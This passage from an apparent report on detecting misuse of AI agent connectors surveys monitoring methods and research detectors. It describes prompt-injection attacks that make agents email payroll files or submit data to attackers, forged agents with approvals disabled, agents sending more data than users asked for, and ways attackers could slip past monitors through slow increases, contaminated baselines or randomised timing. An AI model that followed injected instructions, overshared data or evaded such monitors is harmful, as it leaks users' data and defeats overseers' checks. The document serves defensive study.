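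A company can also turn a threshold into a rate limit, which blocks further actions instead of raising an alert. Errico and colleagues propose limiting calls, text processed and cost for each user and tool. A limit takes effect without waiting for the log and caps the damage from a runaway agent. But a limit that blocks the twelfth send in an hour would interrupt the bursty agent's legitimate work about once every 26 hours. Errico and colleagues don't test their proposal, and they acknowledge that rate limits may fail when a single request triggers actions in several services. For instance, a limit of ten calls per service permits 50 calls across five services.

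### A slow rise

An attacker who knows about the burst alert can send two extra emails an hour, all day. A total of six is ordinary in any single hour, but it is suspicious if it continues. The cumulative-sum rule detects this by carrying small excesses forward from one hour to the next:

$$S_{\text{new}}=\max(0,\;S_{\text{old}}+x-\mu-k)$$

Here, x is the number of sends in the latest hour and μ is the baseline mean. The allowance k keeps small excesses from raising S. S starts at zero and can't go negative, so a quiet week can't offset an attacker's later sends.

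With μ = 4 and k = 1, an hour with six sends adds 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 to S. If the alarm is set at 10, six sends every hour will trigger it after about ten hours, by which time the attacker has sent 20 extra emails. A single hour with 12 sends adds only seven, which doesn't trigger the alarm if S was at zero, so the company still needs a separate rule for bursts.

Exactly five sends every hour would keep S at zero, but real counts vary, and chance can push S over the alarm level even without an attacker. If the legitimate counts follow the Poisson model and each hour is independent, the first false alarm comes after an average of roughly 400 hours. With the burstier counts (variance 12), it comes after about 30. The busy periods that Nixon and colleagues observed would cause even more false alarms, since several busy hours in a row look like a slow rise. Raising the alarm level from 10 to 30 would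 reduce the false alarms, but the steady six sends an hour would then go unnoticed for about 30 hours.

Methods that look back over a whole series can instead search for the points where its mean changed. *A computationally efficient, high-dimensional multiple changepoint procedure* (2020) does this for many series at once, adapts its test to negative binomial counts, and applies the method to terrorist incidents. For connectors, such a method might find a small rise in actions that began in many accounts on the same day. In the paper's simulations, nearly every method did slightly worse when the data also contained a large surge, so a burst may help hide a slower change.

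### A regular beat

Malicious software often runs on a timer. One test for this is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between events divided by the average gap. It is 0 for evenly spaced events and 1 for events that arrive at random at a constant rate. Nixon and colleagues used the same measure to identify bursts, which give values above 1. If an agent runs every five minutes and its gaps have a standard deviation of 15 seconds, the coefficient is 15/300 = 0.05.

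The test should use the start time of each run, because the gaps between individual actions can make a perfectly regular schedule look like a burst. Suppose runs start five minutes apart and each sends three emails two seconds apart. The gaps between emails are then 2, 2 and 296 seconds, with a coefficient of variation of about 1.4.

Other activity in the account can also break up the gaps. A second test handles this by wrapping the timestamps around a circle, as in the model for the time of day, but with the suspected period T as the full turn:

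$$R=\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{2\pi i t_j/T}\right|$$

R is 1 if all n events fall at the same point in the cycle, and close to 0 if they are spread evenly around it. Suppose an account sends 24 emails a day on the hour and another 40 at random times. With T set to one hour, R is about 0.38, while 64 randomly timed emails would typically give about 0.13. But the analyst has to know which period to try, and if they try hundreds, some will appear to show a regular pattern by chance.

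Legitimate scheduled jobs score just as highly on both tests. An hourly sales report is as regular as an hourly theft, and Nixon and colleagues attribute some of the periodic patterns in their data to scheduled jobs. If 30% of a company's legitimate agents and 60% of hostile ones act at regular intervals, regular timing gives a likelihood ratio of only 2. Regular activity that matches no known schedule is more suspicious, because it may come from a script that uses a stolen token. But an attacker who can create a schedule on the platform will produce activity that matches a known schedule, and an attacker with a script can vary the gaps between actions. Gaps drawn at random between zero and ten minutes raise the coefficient of variation to 0.58, and a script that imitates random arrivals can raise it to 1.

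### A large volume in few calls

A detector needs to measure the size of actions, such as the number of records, recipients or bytes involved, as well as count them. The intruder in the Salesloft campaign copied Cloudflare's support cases in one three-minute bulk job, which would add little to a count of calls. An email with a hundred recipients counts as one send, and a single call that shares a folder can expose thousands of files.

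According to Microsoft, the log for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which applications reach Outlook, OneDrive and other Microsoft services, includes the size of each response in bytes. This should help reveal a large download. It is less useful for a sent email or an upload, where the response may be only a short confirmation. All requests in a batch share the same operation ID, so a detector that counts operation IDs would treat the batch as one action. Counting request IDs avoids this.

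The sizes of transfers vary even more than the number of actions. One legitimate video can be a thousand times larger than a typical document, and after a few such files the average no longer shows what is normal. A detector can instead compare the logarithms of the sizes, or check how often the account has moved that much data before. The number of past calls limits how much this second check can show. If none of 1,000 past calls exceeded 20 megabytes, the company can be fairly confident only that such calls make up less than about 0.3% of legitimate ones.

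Many thefts will be small by all of these measures. In Radware's first ShadowLeak demonstration, the agent leaked a name and postal address. A single email with a term sheet attached could do far more damage than a hundred newsletters, but no count or size limit would catch it.

### Microsoft's detections for agents

Microsoft uses a version of these ideas in Entra, its product for managing identities and access. Entra ID Protection builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity and marks the agent as risky when its activity departs from that baseline. The feature covers agents with an identity on Microsoft's Entra Agent ID platform, so it may not cover a ChatGPT or Claude connector.

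Microsoft listed six detections in May 2026. Two compare an agent's activity with its own past. "Sign-in spike" means the agent signed in more often than usual, and "unfamiliar resource access" means it targeted resources it doesn't normally use. A third flags failed attempts to reach resources the agent isn't authorised to access. The other three flag an agent if it signed in for a user whom Microsoft already considers risky, if its activity matched a known attack pattern, or if an administrator confirmed that someone had compromised it.

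All six were offline detections, meaning Microsoft computed them after the event. Microsoft says offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in its reports, compared with five to ten minutes for those computed during a sign-in. Its description of the agent detections doesn't give the threshold for a spike, the length of the baseline or a false-positive rate.

Microsoft interprets a spike as a possible sign of an attacker's automation or of someone reusing a stolen token. In its deployment guidance, Microsoft recommends a policy that automatically blocks risky agents and claims that "legitimate agents are unaffected". That can't always be true, because a legitimate agent can also be unusually active on a given day. In *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026), Microsoft announced that it would begin selling the detections and blocking policies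 in additional packages from early July.

Counting sign-ins is also a poor substitute for counting actions, because an application can reuse the access token from one sign-in until the token expires. According to Microsoft, a token lasts 60 to 90 minutes by default, and sometimes 24 to 28 hours if both the application and the service support continuous checks on access. An agent could send one email or 500 during that time with the same number of sign-ins. An intruder who steals a valid token may not need to sign in at all.

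How closely the number of sign-ins tracks the number of calls depends on the application. OpenAI's platform discards its access token after each call, so a busy ChatGPT connector may request new tokens often, and sign-ins could then rise with calls. The analyst also has to look at the right log. Microsoft separates sign-ins that users make in person from those that software makes on their behalf or under its own identity, and the older view of the log includes only those made in person.

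Microsoft's logs let a company count the actions themselves. Microsoft describes how an investigator can take the session ID from a sign-in and search for it in the logs of Microsoft Graph or the Exchange Online mail service. This finds every action taken with tokens from the same original login. A detector could use the same ID to count sends or deletions per session, which would reveal 500 emails sent after a single sign-in.

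### New agents and contaminated baselines

All these methods need a history, and a new agent has none. As with normal hours, the company can start from the figures for similar agents. Suppose similar agents send four emails an hour, and the company gives this figure the weight of 20 hours of data. If the new agent sends ten emails in its first five hours, its estimated normal rate is (80 + 10) / (20 + 5) = 3.6 an hour. After 100 hours at the same pace, the estimate is (80 + 200) / (20 + 100), or about 2.3.

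*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) compared a baseline from earlier sessions with one that starts afresh each session. Shavit combined logged agent tasks into sessions for 12 simulated users. A detector examined the last 20 calls for changes in how often the agent used each tool, how varied the parameters were and how much time passed between calls. The table gives the share of calls the detector caught under each kind of misuse, with the threshold set to flag 5% of legitimate calls. At that threshold, random guessing would catch 5% of the misuse calls.

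| Misuse | Baseline from the user's earlier sessions | Baseline from the current session |
|---|---|---|
| Another person takes over | 24.2% | 11.9% |
| Behaviour shifts gradually | 12.8% | 14.9% |
| Injected instructions cause a few calls | 7.2% | 11.4% |

A longer history clearly helped when another person took over, but the likelihood ratio was still only about 4.8 (24.2 / 5). For injected calls, it was 1.4 with the longer history and 2.3 without. That makes sense, because one or two malicious calls barely change a window of 20. The users were artificial, and the impostor was always the user whose work differed most, so a real impostor with a similar job might be harder to spot. But real users may have more distinctive habits than these 12 did.

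The session baseline also needed 20 calls before it could detect anything. It was active for 61% of calls in sessions of about 51 calls, but for only 10% in sessions of about 20, where it did little better than chance. The original tasks took three to five calls each, so a session with a single errand would end long before such a detector became active.

Even a long history can go out of date when the agent changes. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage a changing workload, the median trial took 72 steps with Claude Opus 5 and 320 with GLM-5.3. Failed tool calls also rose, from two to eight. A company that replaced Claude Opus 5 with GLM-5.3 could therefore see a jump in activity and errors without any attack. It should start a new baseline after such a change, but it would then have little history again while the agent's behaviour is least familiar.

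The history may also already contain misuse. If an attacker has been sending two extra emails an hour since the first day, the company will measure a mean of six and the cumulative-sum rule will treat the theft as normal. AgentForger would have been an extreme case, because the hostile agent had no legitimate history to compare with. Shavit's test provides little evidence about this problem, because he built the longer baselines only from earlier sessions that he knew to be legitimate. The session baseline could include misuse as it updated, but only from the session under examination.

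A single undetected burst can also distort the baseline. If 59 hours have four sends each and one has 200, the mean rises from 4 to about 7.3 and the variance rises sharply, which makes the next burst look less unusual. The median stays at 4, so it is a safer basis for the baseline, but it fails once misuse affects more than half of the hours.

A patient attacker can also exploit a baseline that updates itself. Suppose the baseline is the average of the last 30 days, and the attacker raises the hourly total by half an email each month. The total stays well within the allowance of one email, but after eight months it has doubled from four an hour to eight. A fixed baseline from a checked period would expose the increase, but it would also flag an agent whose legitimate work had grown by the same amount.

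## What do destination, content and order of actions reveal?

A baseline of times and counts can't show that a single email sent at an ordinary hour is suspicious, even if the company's payroll is attached. A detector can still check where the data went, what it contained, what the agent read beforehand and whether the user's request called for the email. Changes to an agent's settings can give a warning before any data leaves. The worked examples again use invented numbers.

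### One extra email

Suppose a finance manager asks ChatGPT at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday for a summary of her inbox. One message, sent by an attacker, contains hidden instructions. The agent reads it, opens a payroll spreadsheet attached to another message, emails the spreadsheet to an address outside the company, and then gives the manager her summary.

| Signal | What the detector checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
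| Time and count | Hour of the email, number of emails | Normal |
| New recipient | Past recipients | New address at a new domain |
| Outside sharing | The company's own domains | Outside |
| Sensitive content | Text and attachment in the call | Payroll data, if the detector can open the file |
| Order of actions | Earlier calls in the same run | Payroll file opened, then an email to an outsider |
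| Intent | The user's request | A summary doesn't require an email |
| Configuration | Approvals, schedules and connectors | No change |

If the manager had asked the agent to send the payroll file to a new accountant, only the intent row would differ. But checking intent requires the prompt, which the mail service's log doesn't contain.

### New recipients and outside sharing

In the first section's example, 2% of legitimate emails and 60% of malicious ones went to new addresses, which gave a likelihood ratio of 30. The 2% depends heavily on the agent's job. A company can approximate it from past emails with the Good–Turing estimate:

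$$P(\text{next recipient is new})\approx\frac{n_1}{n}$$

Here, n is the number of emails sent and n₁ is the number of addresses that received exactly one of them. If an agent has sent 1,000 emails and 20 addresses received exactly one, the next email has about a 2% chance of going to a new address. For an agent that contacts sales leads, n₁ might be 400, which raises the chance to 40% and lowers the likelihood ratio to 1.5. This use is realistic, since OpenAI lists qualifying and engaging inbound leads among the tasks companies can automate with workspace agents.

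Agents that answer email cause a similar problem. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* lists responding to messages among the agents' tasks, and a reply to a first-time correspondent goes to a new address. Exempting replies to people who wrote first would also exempt replies to an attacker who emails instructions to the agent. The exemption would have covered the AgentForger agent, which emailed its results to the same address that sent its instructions.

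New domains are usually rarer than new addresses, because a new contact often works for a company that is already a customer or supplier. For public mail providers, the detector should check individual addresses, because once one customer uses Gmail, a rule based on domains would accept every Gmail address. An attacker who has taken over a supplier's account would pass both checks.

The detector also needs a history longer than the 30 days of logs that OpenAI keeps. Otherwise, an auditor who receives files once a quarter will look like a new recipient every time. The mailbox's sent folder may go back much further.

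Checking whether a recipient is outside the company needs no history, but many employees write to outsiders all day. The check is more useful for sharing settings, which people may change less often. Notion's developer documentation lists a log event for sharing a page to the web and another for a view by someone whose email domain has access. An investigator could use these events to connect a permission change with a later visit. The web-sharing event is logged when the setting is switched on or off, so a detector that doesn't distinguish the two would also flag an employee who was closing a leak. Publishing a job advert or a help page would also trigger the web-sharing event.

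### Google's rule for database exports

Google Cloud's *Exfiltration* describes a fixed destination rule that raises an alert when an AI agent exports data from Cloud SQL, Google's managed database service, to a storage bucket outside the organisation. Google's detector finds these exports in audit logs and rates them high severity.

Each alert lists the account that made the export, the database, the destination bucket and file, and the scope of the export. The scope can be everything on the database server, one or more databases, particular tables or the result of a query. With these details, an investigator can estimate the loss without access to the attacker's bucket.

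This rule doesn't depend on a baseline, so it works on an agent's first export, and an attacker can't evade it by gradually changing what looks normal. But it covers only one route, and would miss an agent that queried the same database and emailed the answer, or one that exported to an internal bucket that an outsider could read. Google's sample alert identifies the agent by its ID on Google's own agent platform, so the rule may not cover a ChatGPT or Claude connector that uses an employee's account.

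Legitimate exports can also trigger it, such as a nightly copy to an auditor or to a subsidiary with its own Google organisation. Google gives no false-positive rate. It suggests considering whether to revoke the account's permissions during the investigation, but warns that its response steps might affect operations.

A company can also use a destination rule to block calls. The builder of an OpenAI workspace agent can restrict its email to one domain, and OpenAI says administrators can limit the values that calls accept across the whole workspace. The workspace-wide limit matters most in an attack like AgentForger, where the attacker controls the agent's settings, because it should still apply to an agent that the attacker has built.

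### Sensitive content in the call

A content check searches a call's arguments for material such as card numbers, passwords or a "confidential" label. Many companies already run data loss prevention software that does this for ordinary network traffic. However, *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that agents often evade network tools that don't inspect the contents of MCP messages. The check therefore has to run where the arguments are readable, for example in the provider's log or in a gateway between the agent and the connector.

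A call that only shares a file contains no sensitive text, so the detector has to look up the file and its label. Content inspection can also miss sensitive data that has been encoded.

The content check raises false alarms because payroll clerks, lawyers and recruiters send sensitive data as part of their jobs, and because an order number can look like a card number. Combining it with the check for new recipients should reduce these false alarms, but probably by less than if the two signals were independent, because new clients often receive contracts and bank details. Suppose 2% of legitimate emails go to new addresses and 5% contain sensitive data. If the two are independent, only 0.1% of legitimate emails will meet both conditions. If 30% of the emails to new addresses contain sensitive data, the share is 0.6%. If half of all malicious emails meet both conditions, the likelihood ratio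 is 500 in the first case and about 83 in the second.

### A sensitive read followed by an outward write

In the worked example, the agent had to open the payroll file before the file could leave the company. A detector can flag any run that reads a sensitive item and then sends something outside the company. A second rule can look for a write after the agent has read text from an outsider, since an injection has to reach the agent before it can affect what the agent does.

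Both patterns are common in honest work. "Email this file to Ana" requires an agent to read the file and then send it. OpenAI's *Building workspace agents in ChatGPT to complete repeatable, end-to-end work* shows how to build an agent that uses Google Calendar and SharePoint account information every day and sends notifications in Slack. If the Slack channel included a guest from another company, the first rule could flag that agent every day.

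*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to rules that look only at the path from one tool to another. A research agent is supposed to read web pages and write reports, so the path alone can't distinguish a leak from a normal report. Their program, NeuroTaint, checks whether information from a suspect source reached the later call, even in different words. In one of their examples, hidden text on a web page tells an agent to reword a confidential patient note and include it in a memo. The memo reveals the patient's diagnosis and treatment without copying any phrase from the note, so a search for exact matches finds nothing.

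An attacker's text can also cause a write without appearing in it. In another example, a poisoned search result tells an agent to submit its research to the attacker's website before running any code. NeuroTaint replaces the search result with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still submit the research. If it wouldn't, the search result probably caused the submission. The same test on the finance manager's inbox should show that the agent wouldn't send the payroll email without the attacker's message.

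The read and the write may also be days apart. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that stores a confidential financial forecast in its memory on day one and puts it in a report on day four. A detector that examines each run separately would detect only a saved memory and, later, a report based on a memory. NeuroTaint avoids this by keeping a record of the original source with the stored text.

On the researchers' own benchmark, NeuroTaint had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.928, against 0.522 for a path-based method. But it needs the agent's prompts, tool results, memory operations and intermediate reasoning, and a company that buys an agent may not have all of these. It also works offline on a finished log, so it can help explain the payroll email but can't stop it.

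### A write that the request doesn't explain

A detector can check intent by comparing each write with what the user asked for. This is easy when the user asks for a summary, which needs no writes. It is much harder when the user says "deal with my inbox". Even a clear request may imply actions it doesn't mention. For example, "set up a meeting with Ana" implies sending an invitation. An earlier message may also have authorised the write, so the detector needs the conversation history as well as the latest prompt.

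Sometimes the user did ask for an email but the agent put too much in it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, call this data over-exposure and built a program to test agents for it. They define the over-exposed data as:

$$D_{OE}=\bigl(D_{trans}\setminus(D_{nec}\cup D_{int})\bigr)\cap D_{total}$$

D_total is everything the agent retrieved, and D_trans is what it sent. D_int is what the user wanted to send, and D_nec is what the task needed, even if the user didn't mention it. Suppose a user asks the agent to email the date and amount of the latest payment to an auditor. The agent reads a record that also contains the card number and security code, and it sends all four items. The card number and security code are over-exposed because the user didn't ask to send them and the task didn't need them.

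AgentRaft first maps which of an agent's tools can pass data to each other, such as from "read_file" to "send_email". It then writes requests that should make the agent follow each path. During the run, it marks every retrieved field that the user didn't ask to send and tracks those fields through later calls, even if they are altered. When a marked field reaches an outgoing tool, three language models vote on whether the task needed it. Their instructions draw on European, Californian and Chinese privacy laws.

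Lin and colleagues tested four agents, which they built themselves with GPT-5.1 and invented user data.

| What they counted | Total | With over-exposure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths from a source tool to an outgoing tool | 608 | 347 | 57% |
| User requests | 3,035 | 1,158 | 38% |
| Data fields sent in the runs with over-exposure | 2,756 | 1,803 | 65% |

The 38% is the best guide to how often a request leads to over-exposure. The 57% is higher because the researchers generally tried five requests on each path and counted the path if any of them led to over-exposure. The 65% covers only runs with over-exposure, so it doesn't mean two-thirds of everything the agents sent was unnecessary.

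These figures may not apply to commercial products. The researchers collected 6,675 tools from an online marketplace, but the four agents had only 121 functions between them. The list of outgoing tools also includes some that write a file, create a note or add a browser bookmark. Copying a card number into a private note is careless, but it doesn't give the number to an outsider. The results don't show how often agents over-exposed data through email alone.

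The voting system seems fairly accurate on the cases the researchers checked. They manually reviewed 400 requests with over-exposure and found that 16 of the 634 fields the vote flagged were necessary and that it missed 11 over-exposed fields. In the office agent's part of the sample, GPT-4.1 alone wrongly flagged 32 necessary fields, while the vote wrongly flagged four. But every request in the sample involved over-exposure, so the review doesn't measure how often the system would raise a false alarm on a run without over-exposure.

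Two cases from commercial products, neither involving an attacker, suggest that the problem isn't limited to the test agents. A user of the email assistant Shortwave asked it to find a workspace ID and send it to a collaborator, and the agent also sent secret access tokens. A user of another agent, Pokee, wanted to send a Zoom account ID to a course provider, but the agent sent the whole record, including the user's phone number and email address.

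An unexplained field is therefore weak evidence of an attack. If 38% of honest requests and 90% of injected ones led to oversharing, the likelihood ratio would be about 2.4. An entire email that the user didn't request, like the one with the payroll file, is probably much rarer in honest work. AgentRaft's experiment doesn't measure how often this happens, because every request in it called for the agent to pass data to an outgoing tool.

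AgentRaft's definition of over-exposure also leaves out the recipient. If an injected instruction changed only the auditor's address, the agent would send the attacker exactly the data the user meant for the auditor. This would not count as over-exposure, but a check for new recipients could still flag the email.

Lin and colleagues suggest that a live monitor could use AgentRaft's map of tools to flag any sequence of calls the map doesn't include. That might expose an unusual attack, but it would miss the payroll theft, because reading an email and then sending one is a normal sequence for a mail agent.

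How much a detector can learn from intent depends on the source of the misuse. If a dishonest employee asks the agent to email the customer list to a private address, the agent's action matches the request exactly. An intruder who uses a stolen token directly leaves no request to compare with the actions. For a scheduled agent, the detector has to use the agent's standing instructions, but in AgentForger the attacker had written those too.

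### Changes to settings

An attacker may need to change an agent's settings before using it to steal anything. Switching off approvals lets the agent write without asking, a new schedule lets it run without the user, and a newly linked connector gives it access to more data. OpenAI says its Compliance API provides the full configuration of every workspace agent and a log of every change to it. Elastic lists fields that show who linked a connector and what its workspace permissions were before and after a change. A company could use these records to check each change as it appears.

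The check has to include new agents as well as changes to old ones. AgentForger created its agent with approvals already set to "Never ask", so a rule that detected only a switch from "Always ask" might have missed it. The agent had new schedules but no newly linked connectors because, as The Decoder reports, it reused the victim's existing app permissions. ShadowLeak and Check Point's demonstration also relied on connectors the victim had already linked. Many attacks may therefore involve no new connector, while new employees, product launches and changes to an app's scopes all produce legitimate new links.

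Setting up a legitimate agent often involves several of these changes. The daily agent in OpenAI's tutorial needs a schedule and may need newly connected apps. Its builder must also turn off approval for posting if the agent is to post without waiting for a person. All three signals could appear on the day a legitimate agent first runs. They are more suspicious when an agent that has run unchanged for months suddenly gains a schedule and loses its approvals.

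The details of a configuration change can reveal more than the fact that it happened. Unlike a single daily schedule, a dozen hourly schedules staggered five minutes apart are unusual. An instruction to fetch orders from an outside email address may be an even clearer sign of misuse, since few legitimate agents need to do this. Zenity says its product would detect a forged agent from these details and would flag automatic approval of sensitive actions. This is plausible, but Zenity sells the product and gives no false-positive rate.

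A company can also ask the person named as the agent's builder whether they created it. AgentForger's victim had only clicked a link and would have said no, but a dishonest employee would say yes and probably have a reason ready.

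## How well do detectors perform in tests?

Researchers have tested several detectors that look for attacks in the calls an AI agent makes. Some catch most of the attacks in their own test data and flag only a few per cent of legitimate sessions. But most of the data is artificial, and none of the tests measures how much the time of day or the number of actions contributes to detection.

The most useful results are recall (the share of attacks that a detector catches) and the false-positive rate. Recall divided by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio of an alert. Many studies also report the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen legitimate session. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

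### What the content of calls adds

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much better a detector performs when it reads the text of an agent's calls. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. Eight language models produced 605 legitimate sessions by carrying out the tasks without interference. The 3,797 attacked sessions all come from one model, GLM-4-Flash. An attacker changed what the agent passed to a tool, what the tool returned or, in 82% of these sessions, both.

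Zavrak compared two kinds of information about each call. The metadata was the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments, which is a number that reveals little except whether two calls had the same arguments. The content was the arguments and the response themselves, converted into embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings).

Some of the detectors were graph neural networks, for which Zavrak turned each session into a graph with one point per call. Links joined two calls if they were consecutive or if text from the first call's response reappeared in the second call's arguments. The network combined information about each call with information about the calls linked to it, then scored the whole session. It could do this only after the session had ended, so it could support an investigation but not block a call.

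The results depended heavily on how Zavrak divided the data. In the stricter test, Zavrak used 70% of the tasks for training, 10% for choosing when to stop training and 20% for the final test, so the test tasks were new to the detector. In the easier test, Zavrak divided the sessions at random, so the same task could appear in both training and testing. The table shows the AUROC for one of the networks.

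| Information | Unfamiliar tasks | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

A detector that uses metadata scores slightly higher on a random split of the data than one that uses content scores on unfamiliar tasks. But different tasks use different tools, so the metadata detector can learn to recognise the tasks instead of the attacks. A company whose agent does the same job every day could reasonably test a detector on familiar tasks, though it can't assume the attacks will be familiar too.

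Another network, GraphSAGE, did slightly better on unfamiliar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.917 using content. It caught 76.9% of attacks and flagged 10.7% of legitimate sessions, a likelihood ratio of about 7. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, did better without using the graph. It caught 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of legitimate sessions, a ratio of about 13. The improvement over metadata therefore came mainly from the text, and the more complicated model added little.

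Metadata could still help detect connector misuse. The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly changed the text of calls, not the choice of tools, so a detector without the text had little evidence to use. An injected instruction that makes an agent send an extra email would also change which tools it uses. Zavrak's metadata also left out the time of each call and the number of calls, so the 0.640 result doesn't show whether either signal would help.

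The results for content may be somewhat inflated, because every attacked session came from GLM-4-Flash and a detector could partly be recognising that model's writing style. Zavrak checked that the metadata didn't reveal the model, but couldn't rule out that the text did.

Attacks that changed only the arguments were the hardest to catch. In one run, GraphSAGE caught 36.8% of them, compared with 81.8% of attacks that changed only the response and 86.9% of those that changed both. The test included only 57 argument-only attacks, though. An attacker who replaces the recipient of a legitimate email changes a single argument, so this kind of theft could be particularly easy to miss.

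Performance was also much worse on ATBench, a second dataset of 999 sessions, half of them attacked. A typical session has only two or three calls. XGBoost caught 64.3% of the attacks and flagged 27.4% of the legitimate sessions, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. A short errand such as emailing a file to Ana is probably more like these sessions than like a long automated task.

All these detectors need examples of attacks to learn from, and a company may have very few. A network that Zavrak trained on 1% of the labelled RAS-Eval sessions had an AUROC of 0.584, compared with 0.944 when trained on all of them. Training it first on legitimate sessions alone didn't reliably help. Zavrak also cites an earlier detector, trained on about 35,000 synthetic records, that flagged 66.7% of legitimate activity.

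### Learning an agent's usual workflow

A detector can work without attack examples by learning what an agent normally does. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents such a detector, built at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese technology company Ant Group. It uses the order of an agent's calls and their inputs and outputs, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. It doesn't need the user's prompt or the agent's reasoning.

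One of their test agents takes a patient's symptoms, finds the right hospital departments and fetches a checklist from each. TraceAegis would learn its workflow as follows:

1. It collects the sequences of calls from legitimate runs.
2. It gives each tool a level, starting with the tool's earliest position in any run. It then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all runs. Orthopaedics and psychiatry can come in either order, so they end up on the same level.
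3. It splits each run into shorter paths with one tool from each level. A run that visits both departments becomes two paths, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.
4. A language model writes a rule for each path, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then merges the rules for paths that use the same tools, so that the rule might cover both knee and arm pain.
5. When a new run arrives, TraceAegis splits it in the same way. It flags the run if any path is new. If all the paths are familiar, a language model checks whether the details fit the rules, and TraceAegis flags the run if they don't.

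The last step would flag an agent that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry, even though the agent has used the same tools in that order before. For a mail agent, the equivalent might be sending a payroll file to a customer. A detector that checked only the order of calls would miss both.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They wrote the tasks themselves and produced 1,300 legitimate and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs followed a new sequence of steps, for example because a user asked the clinic agent to search for sensitive files or a tool returned malicious instructions. The other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong details, such as a request for an audit service sent to the equipment department.

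With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the clinic agent's abnormal runs and 93.3% of the purchasing agent's. The paper doesn't give the number of legitimate runs in the test or a false-positive rate, but its other results fit a test with 300 legitimate and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. If so, TraceAegis wrongly flagged 3.3% of the clinic agent's legitimate runs and 7% of the purchasing agent's, which gives likelihood ratios of about 29 and 13.

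Results depended heavily on the language model. On the same assumption, the false-positive rate ranged from 1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the purchasing agent to 36% with the much smaller Gemma 3 on the clinic agent. When runs were not split into paths, the F1 score for the clinic agent with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.965 to 0.756 because the rules mixed up the requirements of different departments.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis inside a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. The company's own testers altered the agent's workflow, for example by making it write its report before it had checked its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such changes (94.3%). This is better evidence than the results from the two invented agents, but the attacks were still staged, and the researchers report no false-positive rate for this test.

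All three agents follow a fairly fixed workflow. An office assistant that answers mail, books meetings and edits documents has far more legitimate sequences of actions, and TraceAegis would flag every one that was new to it. TraceAegis would probably work better for a workspace agent with one repeated task than for a general assistant.

### Watching tool events in a smart home

*AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach to Zavrak and ignored the content of calls. Its detector runs on a small computer in a home where an AI agent controls lights, locks and cameras. It records when the agent installs a new tool server or uses a tool, and when data leaves the home. For outgoing data, it also records the destination and the number of bytes.

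Every ten seconds, AegisMCP builds a graph of the latest events. The points are agents, tools, devices and outside servers, and each event is a link between two of them. It also summarises each session by its duration, the number of steps, any unusual sequences and how soon an action followed an installation. A small neural network scores each new link, and AegisMCP combines this with four other scores:

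$$s=w_1s_{\text{link}}+w_2s_{\text{session}}+w_3s_{\text{novelty}}+w_4s_{\text{attributes}}+w_5s_{\text{structure}}$$

The session score comes from the summary. The novelty score is 1 if that kind of event hasn't happened for a set period, and 0 otherwise. The attribute score covers details such as the destination and number of bytes, and the structure score reflects how many other links the two points have. The researchers chose the weights, w₁ to w₅, using data kept separate from the final test. AegisMCP raises an alert if the total passes one of two thresholds. Fixed rules can make an alert more serious, for instance if the agent unlocks a door at night.

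The test home had 19 simulated devices and one real camera with a siren. Zhan and colleagues generated 24 to 48 hours of activity containing tens of thousands of sessions, 10% of which were attacks. In one type of attack, the agent read a configuration file, summarised it and sent the result to an outside server. In the other, it installed a malicious tool server and used it repeatedly. The researchers divided the data by session and compared AegisMCP with simpler detectors. They set each detector's threshold to flag at most 2% of legitimate sessions in the tuning data.

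| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| AegisMCP | 0.985 | 55.7% |
| Network traffic only | 0.975 | 12.7% |
| Order of tool calls | 0.944 | 22.8% |

The first two detectors have almost the same AUROC, but AegisMCP caught more than four times as many attacks. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including those that would raise too many false alarms to be useful. A company that compares products by AUROC could therefore choose a worse detector.

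If AegisMCP's false positive rate were exactly 2%, its likelihood ratio would be about 28, but the real rate in the test is unclear. If there were 20,000 sessions in 48 hours and 90% were legitimate, a 2% rate would mean 7.5 false alarms an hour. Zhan and colleagues report 0.072 an hour, or about one every 14 hours. The threshold may have produced far fewer false alarms in the final test than in the tuning data, or the two figures may be based on different counts.

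A more serious problem is that the researchers used rules, with some manual checks, to decide which sessions were attacks, and one rule flagged agents that installed a new server and then used it. AegisMCP checks for much the same pattern, so its success is partly agreement between two similar sets of rules. The researchers also split the data by session, which allowed the same type of attack to appear in both training and testing. Zavrak's results show how much that kind of overlap can help a detector.

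### Tests at Uber

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few tests on a company's real agent logs. The detector had run at the ride-hailing company Uber for more than ten months, had covered over 7,200 computers and was processing more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. The agents were programming tools such as Cursor and Claude Code, so their work differs from that of an assistant with access to mail and customer records.

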